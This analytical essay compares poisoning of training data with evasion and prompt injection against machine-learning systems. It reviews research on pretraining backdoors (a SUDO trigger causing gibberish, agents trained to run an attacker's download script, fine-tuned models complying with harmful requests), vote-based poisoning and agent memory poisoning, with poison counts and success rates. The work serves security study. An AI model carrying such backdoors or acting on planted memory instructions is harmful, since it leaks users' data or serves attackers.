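| Prompt injection | 4 | 0 |
| Evasion | 3 | 2 |
| Training data | 1 | 0 |
| Model files, or the places that store them | 3 | 1 |
| Stolen credentials | 2 | 1 |

Seven of the thirteen attacks went through operational data and one through training data. The two real cases of evasion are the phishing pages with altered logos that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, and ProKYC, a tool criminals could buy to get past banks' identity checks with fake documents and deepfake videos. The training data attack was a demonstration by researchers from Google and other institutions, who targeted ten large datasets collected from the web.

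EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counted 68 case studies in the catalogue, so thirteen are a small part of it, and another set might give a different ratio. Nine of the thirteen were also demonstrations, including all four prompt injections. Demonstrations show which attacks researchers find interesting and possible, but criminals may prefer others.

The catalogue had 33 case studies in October 2025 and has grown quickly but unevenly since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike that added more than 20 case studies as it extended coverage of language models and AI agents. Prompt injection against company chatbots was also among the first attacks the project scripted for defenders to practise against. A catalogue built this way will contain a lot of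 prompt injection, partly because attackers use it and partly because the contributors were looking for it.

Labels can also distort a count. Trend Micro describes its work on exposed registries as "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE lists it as an exercise, and an intruder could have altered the stored models rather than the training data. Counting it as data poisoning would double the number of training data cases in the table. The ATLAS entry "Poisoned AI Agent Tool" also sounds like an attack on training data, but it describes a tool that misleads a finished agent while the agent is running, which need not involve training data.

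Reports from companies that have suffered attacks avoid the bias towards demonstrations. In IBM's latest annual study of data breaches (2026), more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The share rose from 13% to 21% in one year, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The study covered breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*. All of these organisations had suffered a breach, so the 21% is not a rate for companies in general.

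The most expensive attacks on AI in the study were model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. Both are attacks through the finished model. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model to reconstruct sensitive training data, which suggests that even an attacker who wants the training data may do better to query the model than to break into where the data is stored. However, a rare attack can have a high average cost. IBM also found that 92% of the organisations with a breach of this kind lacked proper access controls for AI, so many of them may have been easy to attack at either stage.

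### Poisoning that nobody notices

All of these records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and poisoning is probably harder to notice. Let Nₒ be the true number of attacks through operational data and Nₜ the true number through training data, and let dₒ and dₜ be the shares of each that somebody detects and reports. The ratio in the records is then

(Nₒ × dₒ) / (Nₜ × dₜ).

If attacks on training data and operational data were equally common, but those on operational data were seven times as likely to be discovered, recorded attacks on operational data would outnumber those on training data by seven to one.

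An attack on operational data happens at a particular moment, and the input that caused it is often still in a log. For example, the phishing pages fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the product flagged them, and researchers later found them in its logs. To discover poisoning, somebody has to notice that a model makes strange errors, suspect the training data and find the responsible examples, perhaps among millions that another company collected years before. An engineer who notices the errors may blame poor data, retrain the model and never report an attack.

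Evasion goes unrecorded too. If a phishing page had fooled every part of the detector, it would have triggered no alert and might not have ended up in anyone's study. So dₒ is also well below 1, and the size of the bias depends on the ratio between dₒ and dₜ, which nobody seems to have measured. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers were as uninformative as those about data quality, and the researchers discarded both sets.

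People are also more likely to notice attacks they already know about. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an interview study in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common attacks, including evasion and poisoning. Those who do look for attacks often look for evasion. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that four in five organisations in IBM's 2025 study were assessing the risk of evasion.

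The detection bias affects the four real incidents but not the nine demonstrations from the ATLAS table, because researchers publish their own demonstrations. The real incidents include two evasion cases and no poisoning cases, which is too few to support a conclusion even without the bias. The records show that real attackers use operational data, but they give little reason to think that poisoning is rare. The figures on access are better evidence that training data is safer, because practitioners can report who is able to change a dataset even if they have never detected an attack on it.

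## The case that poisoned training data does more harm with less effort

Poisoning can be the greater risk even when a company guards its training data much better than its operational data, because risk also depends on how much damage a successful attack does. As the threshold example showed, evasion gets one input past the model, while a poisoned model stays wrong for every user until somebody retrains it.

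Suppose a fraudster needs c hours to disguise one payment so that a bank's detector accepts it. Disguising n payments takes nc hours. If he instead spends F hours planting a backdoor and t hours adding the trigger to each payment, n payments take F + nt hours. Poisoning takes less time once n exceeds F/(c − t). If planting the backdoor takes 200 hours, disguising a payment takes one hour and adding the trigger takes almost no time, poisoning is faster after about 200 payments. He can also sell the trigger to other criminals, who need no skill to use it.

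This calculation makes poisoning look better than it is in two ways. If only one attempt in ten gets into the training data, the fraudster will spend 2,000 hours on average before he succeeds. Evasion can also take less effort with practice, since a disguise that has got past the detector once will often get past it again. Much therefore depends on F, which depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker needs.

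### A limit on what a learner can tolerate

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Michael Kearns and Ming Li considered a learner that gets each training example from an honest source with probability 1 − β and from an adversary with probability β. The adversary knows how the learner works and can send any example with any label. Kearns and Li proved that, in all but trivial problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if β is ε/(1 + ε) or more, however much data or computing power it has. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold for β is about 4.8%.

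A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose newsletters make up 5% of a company's mail, and a spam filter has to learn from examples whether the company counts them as spam. It trains on 1,000 correctly labeled emails, including 50 newsletters, plus another 50 newsletters that an attacker has given the opposite label. The training data now contains 50 newsletters marked as spam and 50 marked as legitimate. It would be the same if the true label were reversed, so no algorithm can work out which 50 are honest. Whichever label the filter learns, it will get 5% of the mail wrong if the true label is the other one. The attacker needed to supply 50 of the 1,050 training emails, or 4.8%.

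The theorem doesn't guarantee safety below that share. A badly designed learner can fail with much less poison, as the threshold detector in the first section did when a single extreme reading moved its average. But the theorem fits the intuition that an attacker needs a lot of poisoned data to cause a lot of errors. For a language model that learns from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 4.8% is about 12 billion tokens.

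In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this kind of general damage in language models. They trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and the other on partly corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text, which is higher the worse a model predicts what comes next. They proved that if the training objective responds smoothly to the corruption, the damage generally grows with the square of the corrupted share, so cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth. In their experiments, the extra perplexity also grew as a power of the share, but it did not follow the square rule, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They used larger corrupted shares than researchers who plant backdoors do.

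A backdoor avoids Kearns and Li's limit because it need not raise the overall error rate. Their ε is an average over ordinary inputs. If a share p of those inputs contains the trigger, getting them all wrong adds at most p to a model's error rate. The attacker in the newsletter example had to match the honest newsletters one for one. Matching only the inputs that make up a share p of the honest data takes p/(1 + p) of the training set, which is tiny if p is tiny. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, he has nothing to match and the theorem sets no minimum. Only experiments can show how many examples a real model needs to learn the trigger.

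### Two hundred and fifty documents

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), the first researchers to plant backdoors during pretraining, also measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, their attacker mostly controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. They considered this practical, partly because an attacker could edit a good deal of Wikipedia. But 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, and developers use more data for larger models. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison.

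*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

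Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model with the backdoor wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. According to Anthropic's account, the researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and they could test for it straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, usually shows up reliably only after further training.

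To test the models, the researchers took 300 clean passages, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents and the standard amount of data for each size, the models ended up roughly as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
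|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack worked on all four model sizes. It had the weakest effect on the smallest model, even though the poisoned share of that model's training data was over 20 times the largest model's. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart, and with 100 the attack failed on all of them.

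Perplexity on the control passages, which lacked the trigger, stayed low throughout, so the poison had not made the models worse in general. The runs with half and twice the data showed that extra clean text did not protect a model of a given size. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether its dataset held 6 billion tokens or 24 billion.

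The 250 documents had a reported average length of 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. That is about one in every 620,000 tokens of the largest dataset. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1% of the same dataset would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them with a short program in seconds.

### Why the count matters more than the share

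In the threshold detector, each clean reading pulled the average back towards its correct value, so more clean data weakened the poison. Clean web text doesn't weaken a backdoor this way, probably because it almost never contains the trigger and so does little to make the model unlearn the planted response. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest could offset any dilution that does occur.

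To check that the result was not specific to gibberish, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. The new poisoned documents switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn to switch languages. A poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

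In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a more dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when the trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, to keep the backdoor hidden. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack required. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that did not. It did worse than the original Llama on standard tests, but the poison did not cause this, because a model fine-tuned without poison did even worse.

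The researchers then tried the German backdoor on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned examples made up at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The number of poisoned examples needed does rise slightly as the dataset grows. According to a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 results, a hundred times as much data raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth, though they warn that other formulas would fit too. The developer's settings can matter more than the amount of data. The learning rate controls how far each example shifts the parameters, and cutting it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number from 20 to 90 on the 1,000-example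 dataset.

Few of the developers surveyed by Grosse and colleagues were exposed to an attacker who needs to alter 10 to 30% of the training data. If a few hundred documents are enough, a developer who takes 1% of a very large dataset from public sources could be exposed too.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

A trigger that makes a chatbot talk gibberish is a nuisance. A website owner could use one to stop chatbots from quoting his pages, but a criminal would rather have the model leak files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but says it does not prove that an attacker could install a complex data-theft scheme in a frontier model. Anthropic also leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for backdoors that bypass safety rules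 or corrupt code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach because any random text will do.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since planted a much more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. That would let the attacker run any code he chose on the user's machine, and he could rewrite the script at any time without modifying the model again.

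They used two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of the company under attack. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned:

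| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A single attempt succeeds far less often than the 92.7% suggests. If all prompts were equally susceptible, the figure would correspond to a chance of about 8% per attempt, and somewhat more if some prompts were more susceptible than others. That may still be enough for an attacker, since a widely used agent would encounter the trigger many times. Clean models never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

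An attacker who plants a backdoor normally also has to present the trigger, but when the trigger is a file path, the victim supplies it. Some poisoning needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models so that their answers favored one brand over another, or described California as larger than Texas, for anyone who asked.

Most of the successful poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary technical prose. One document, a programmer's note about a routine repair, mentioned in passing that a certain file path now requires the attacker's command. Mock conversations in which an assistant issued the command worked much less well. After training on these conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 3.2% of prompts when the file path was the trigger.

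But the attack needed a lot of poison. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest agent responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, again in 32 tries. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is rough, because the 1.4% comes from a single training run and because these agents, unlike the gibberish models, had gone through further training. Still, it suggests that producing a precise and harmful behaviour takes far more poison than producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues also trained all model sizes on the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

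Getting documents into a developer's dataset is a separate obstacle. Anthropic argues that it was always the main one, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page got in could make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that an attacker posting poison in public comment sections would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 past a developer's filters. Hu and colleagues' attack used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data. At the same rate, it would require hundreds of millions of pages.

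### Whether poison survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to survive the training that follows. Most developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. If this training removes the backdoor, users are never exposed to it, and the claim that a poisoned model stays wrong until somebody retrains it is much weaker.

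Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a backdoor. They fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the German backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success to below 30%. (Hu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that poison survives later training, but the study's appendix reports the opposite.) The test favoured the defender, however, because the examples taught the model the reverse of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know what behaviour an attacker has planted cannot choose examples to counteract it. When the researchers continued pretraining the model on clean text instead, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

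Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of poison on models of up to 7 billion parameters, then put every model through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three kinds survived this training. One backdoor still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing its trigger, and this attack worked even with 0.001% of the data poisoned. Another still made models repeat their private instructions when the trigger appeared. The third kind, which planted false beliefs, also persisted. The fourth, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

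These results suggest that later training mostly removes behaviour it directly contradicts. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so thousands of examples contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply. Developers have no reason to teach a model what to do after a meaningless string, so there may be no examples that contradict a backdoor that produces gibberish. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fits this pattern. In its experiments, poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO on harmlessness data then deactivated it.

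The pattern has at least one exception. In one of their Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with only harmless instructions. After about 100,000 of these, the backdoor had almost stopped working, although none of the later examples showed the model refusing anything. Enough ordinary training alone can apparently weaken some backdoors. This backdoor came from fine-tuning, though, and one learned during pretraining may be harder to remove.

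Hu and colleagues' results support that suspicion. Their agents went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on real terminal tasks. With the file path as the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The attack had rarely worked before this training because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable.

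DPO can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. DPO on 10,000 mathematical examples made the attack less successful on a model with 3 billion parameters, but the attack still worked more than half the time. The model's scores on ordinary reasoning tests also fell.

Pretraining data can have lasting effects even when nobody has tampered with it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models pretrained on different kinds of text about AI. Those trained on favourable accounts behaved better than the others, and still did after identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. An attacker would need far more than 250 documents to change the general tone of a dataset, but these results weaken the assumption that later training removes the effects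 of pretraining.

### Subtler behaviour and larger models

Graf and colleagues tested a subtler kind of poison that an advertiser might want. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They scored each model by how often it gave a sentence favouring the promoted brand a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

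With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the score rose by about 20 percentage points at every model size. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the increase, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, went from 19 points above its clean counterpart to 2.6 points above. When Graf and colleagues used comments without "user" and "assistant" labels, which are harder for a filter to spot, the two largest models kept almost none of the increase.

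Hu and colleagues found the reverse, that their backdoor worked better in larger models. The difference may come from the trigger, because training on general conversation could easily weaken a model's opinions about brands but would rarely affect a link between a file path and a command. Model size may also matter less than the kind of preference and the later training, since the brand preferences Zhang and colleagues planted persisted, even after DPO, in larger models than Graf and colleagues used.

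Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but say they could not afford to check. The largest models that any of these researchers poisoned during pretraining were the 13-billion-parameter models in the 2025 study, which had no later training. The largest models that were poisoned during pretraining and then trained further had about 7 billion parameters.

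## The view that the two kinds of data cannot be kept apart

In many machine learning systems, the developer stores the inputs that the finished model receives and trains the next version on them. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reach the training data and the operational data separately, as arguments about which kind is safer usually assume. On a third view, the training data in such systems is only as secure as the operational data it came from.

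This can happen with the threshold detector, whose threshold starts at 5. Suppose the operator stores every reading the detector accepts, labels it "normal", and retrains once a week. An attacker disguises three hostile inputs so that they read 4.9, and they pass. The normal group is now 1, 2, 3, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9, with a mean of 3.45, so retraining moves the threshold to 5.725. The next week the attacker sends three inputs that read 5.7, which the original detector would have flagged. They pass too, and retraining moves the threshold to 6.1. A hostile input that reads 6 now passes without any disguise.

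The attacker has changed the training set with only the access that any user has. Each successful evasion has also become a poisoned example. His progress slows as the normal group grows, because each new reading has less effect on the mean. If he keeps sending three readings a week just below the threshold, he needs about eleven weeks to move the threshold to 7. Three planted readings of 10 would do this at once. Genuine normal readings would slow him further, since the operator stores those too.

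This attack works because the detector labels its own training data. In other systems the labels come from users or staff, which changes what an attacker can do.

### Spam filters that retrain on users' mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that filters everyone's email with SpamBayes and regularly retrains the filter, perhaps once a week, on the mail it receives. The paper makes a "contamination assumption", that the victim will later train on emails the attacker can send. Here the attacker writes the body of each email but not the headers, and the filter always learns from his emails as spam. He doesn't have to break into anything, because an organisation that trains on all its mail will include his emails automatically. If staff label the mail by hand, they will correctly mark his emails as spam.

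In their version of the dictionary attack, the researchers started with a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and added emails that each contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. After they added 101 of these emails, or 1% of the training set, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

So few emails were enough because of how SpamBayes scores words. If a word appears in a share s of the spam and a share h of the legitimate mail, its raw score is s/(s + h), and a higher score counts towards spam. Suppose "invoice" appears in 100 of the 5,000 legitimate emails and 5 of the 5,000 spam emails, which gives it a score of about 0.05, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After the attack it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to about 0.51. Most words are rare in the original mail, so 101 emails can change the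 scores of thousands of words. However, the attack is easier to spot than one might expect from 1% of the messages, because the attack emails contain so many words. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, which a contractor might use to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words he expects to find in the bid. In a test with 20 target emails, the researchers added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. The attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets when the attacker guessed only 30% of each target's words.

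Spammers have tried to poison a real filter more directly. Gmail learns partly from users who report that a message is or is not spam, so spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. These spammers controlled the labels as well as the emails, whereas the attackers in Nelson and colleagues' study could not control the labels. Bursztein does not say whether any attempt succeeded, but the attempts show that criminals do target training data when ordinary users can contribute to it.

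### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known case of users corrupting a system by talking to it. When Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that it would record its conversations and become smarter the more people talked to it. Within 16 hours, many of its messages were abusive. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, classify this as data poisoning through a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs influence the data it learns from next. They consider poisoning especially relevant to models that developers continuously update with new data.

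But some of the abuse may have involved no learning. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), Tay would repeat a message if a user told it to "repeat after me". Exploiting that feature is an attack through operational data, and a model that never learned anything would be just as vulnerable. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay parroting users at first and later producing offensive posts of its own, which sounds more like learning. None of these accounts separates the tweets Tay copied from those it had learned to write, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than one might expect from its fame.

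### Federated learning

In federated learning, use and training can happen on the same device. A phone keyboard, for example, can learn from what its owner types and send a central server only the resulting changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes from all the phones, sends out the new model and repeats the process. Keeping the typed text on the phone protects privacy, but it also prevents the developer from inspecting the training data.

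An attacker who controls one participant can poison that participant's data, or skip the data and send the server false parameter changes. Suppose ten sites share the threshold detector and the server averages the thresholds they propose. If nine sites propose 5 and the tenth proposes 25, the average is 7. One participant among n has to exaggerate by n × d to move the average by d. The server can limit this by refusing extreme proposals. If no site may propose more than 1 above the current threshold of 5, the attacker can raise the average only to 5.1. Some federated systems encrypt the individual changes so that the server can read only their total, which makes an extreme proposal harder to detect.

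### Chatbots that learn from votes

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and developers can train later versions on these votes. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that such feedback usually comes from people using the deployed model, so an attacker could vote in ways that make later versions favour a political group or an unscientific claim.

A voter has less control than someone who writes training examples, because the model writes the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then votes for the false statement whenever it appears. The false statement has to appear sometimes so that the attacker can vote for it, but not every time, because a vote changes the model little if it would have given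 that answer anyway.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 votes, 200 of them malicious. The malicious votes supported the claim that a "wag", an invented animal, lives in the African jungle. When later given a choice between this claim and the truth, the model chose the claim 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The figure was 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin prompt. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. As with backdoors planted in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

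The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 votes, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news even when 40% of the votes were malicious. With 10,000 votes, half of them malicious, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. After 200 malicious votes out of 2,000, the model left out a security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe in a new animal.

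The size of the effect also depended heavily on the training method. These results come from a method that learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers report effects of only 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable, but it is far below 51%. They also assembled the votes themselves and did not attack a live service, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

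### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Some systems carry information from one input to the next without training. A retrieval store, such as Copilot's email database, is a collection of documents that a language model searches before it answers. An AI agent may also write its own memory, with notes on the user's preferences and how it completed earlier tasks. A false entry in this memory can persist, just as the planted email could in Copilot's database.

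Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe agent memory in two steps. Write x_t for the user's request in session t, M for the memory and τ_t for the record of the session, including any emails or web pages the agent read. Then

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t) and M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t).

The agent first retrieves entries c_t that seem relevant to the request, then updates the memory M after the session. Repeated retraining has much the same form, with the parameters in place of M, since in both cases the data the system receives affects its later behavior.

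Memory poisoning therefore shares features with both evasion and training data poisoning. The attacker needs only the access that evasion requires, such as the ability to send an email, but the effect can last as long as that of poisoned training data. It usually affects fewer people, because a memory often belongs to one user, while all users share the model's parameters. The damage should also be easier to repair if someone finds the poisoned entry, because the operator can delete it without retraining the model.

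Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways an outsider's text can get into an agent's memory. The text may tell the agent to remember something, or it may look useful enough for the agent to save under a standing rule. The agent may include it when summarising a long conversation. Or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, along with any step the attacker slipped in. This last route is the closest to training. Some agents revise a procedure each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so the attacker's step becomes more firmly established. The attacker has to succeed only once, and current agents have no reliable record of where a memory came from. In the paper's tests on two agents, attacks succeeded about half the time on average.

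Published success rates vary widely. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents and web pages to plant false memories about a user, and got them stored up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These figures measure only whether the assistant stored the memory. Other results depend on generous assumptions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack's reported success rate of over 70% came largely from idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that some attackers in the literature would need the user's password. Another attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

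Yang and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who could add text to a single tool result, such as an email the agent opened, and do nothing afterwards. The email might falsely state, for example, that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the agent stores that instruction as a preference, it could leak every later invoice as well as the first, whereas an agent without memory might leak just one.

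They tested five memory systems with an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later tasks. For the "refined text" column, another model had improved the attacker's wording by trial and error for each memory system. The last column comes from a separate test in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered several kinds of work.

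| Memory system | Plain text | Refined text | After a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the plain text, or some version of it, almost every time. They differed much more in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM retrieved it in about 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in only a third. This was partly because Graphiti searches short facts extracted from past sessions, which often left out the attacker's text. A long harmless history weakened the attack mainly because the poison had to compete with other memories. But a low rate per task can still add up over a run. In that test, Memora's agent obeyed the attacker in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the runs included at least one such task.

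The experiments also suggest that repair takes more than deleting the original poisoned entry, because copies of the attacker's instruction can remain in memory. An agent that follows a poisoned entry records what it did, and that record can contain the instruction. With the refined text in A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks in which poison resurfaced involved at least one such copy.

### Poisoning and evasion together

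Even if a system never learns from its inputs, an attacker who can reach both kinds of data can use poisoning to make evasion easier. *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) simulates this for software that tells distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and batteries, how much power to supply. False commands could damage equipment. A detector at the device predicts the right command from local conditions and raises an alarm if the command received differs too much from the prediction.

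The detector learned from 1,000 past records, and the researchers poisoned 10% or 30% of them by altering the commands. They then tested it on false commands. Those that differed from the correct value by only 40% were the hardest to catch. In the test with these commands, an ordinary detector trained with 30% of the records poisoned was 81.5% accurate when the poisoned commands were also off by 40%, but 71.1% accurate when they were off by 100%. With 10% of the records poisoned, the same change lowered accuracy much less, from 85.3% to 82.5%.

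Ordinary training penalises the square of each error, so a few badly wrong records can distort the result. The researchers' alternative penalises large errors only in proportion to their size. It also uses 200 expert-checked records to decide which errors count as large and when to raise an alarm. In the worst case above, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.6% and the share of false commands caught from 47.3% to 63.2%.

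This study only partly supports the view that the two kinds of data cannot be kept apart. The attacker poisons the old records and falsifies the new commands separately, and the detector never retrains on commands it has let through. The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the 200 checked records, so it works by keeping some of the data apart.

### Systems that keep the distinction

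A developer who trains a model once on a frozen dataset and gives it no memory can keep the two kinds of data separate. A road sign classifier with fixed parameters can repeatedly misread a sign with a sticker on it without learning from those inputs. The same is true of a chatbot without memory or a retrieval store, if its developer never trains on users' conversations or votes. The frozen dataset may already contain poisoned data if the developer collected it from the public web, but an attacker cannot alter it by sending inputs to the finished model.

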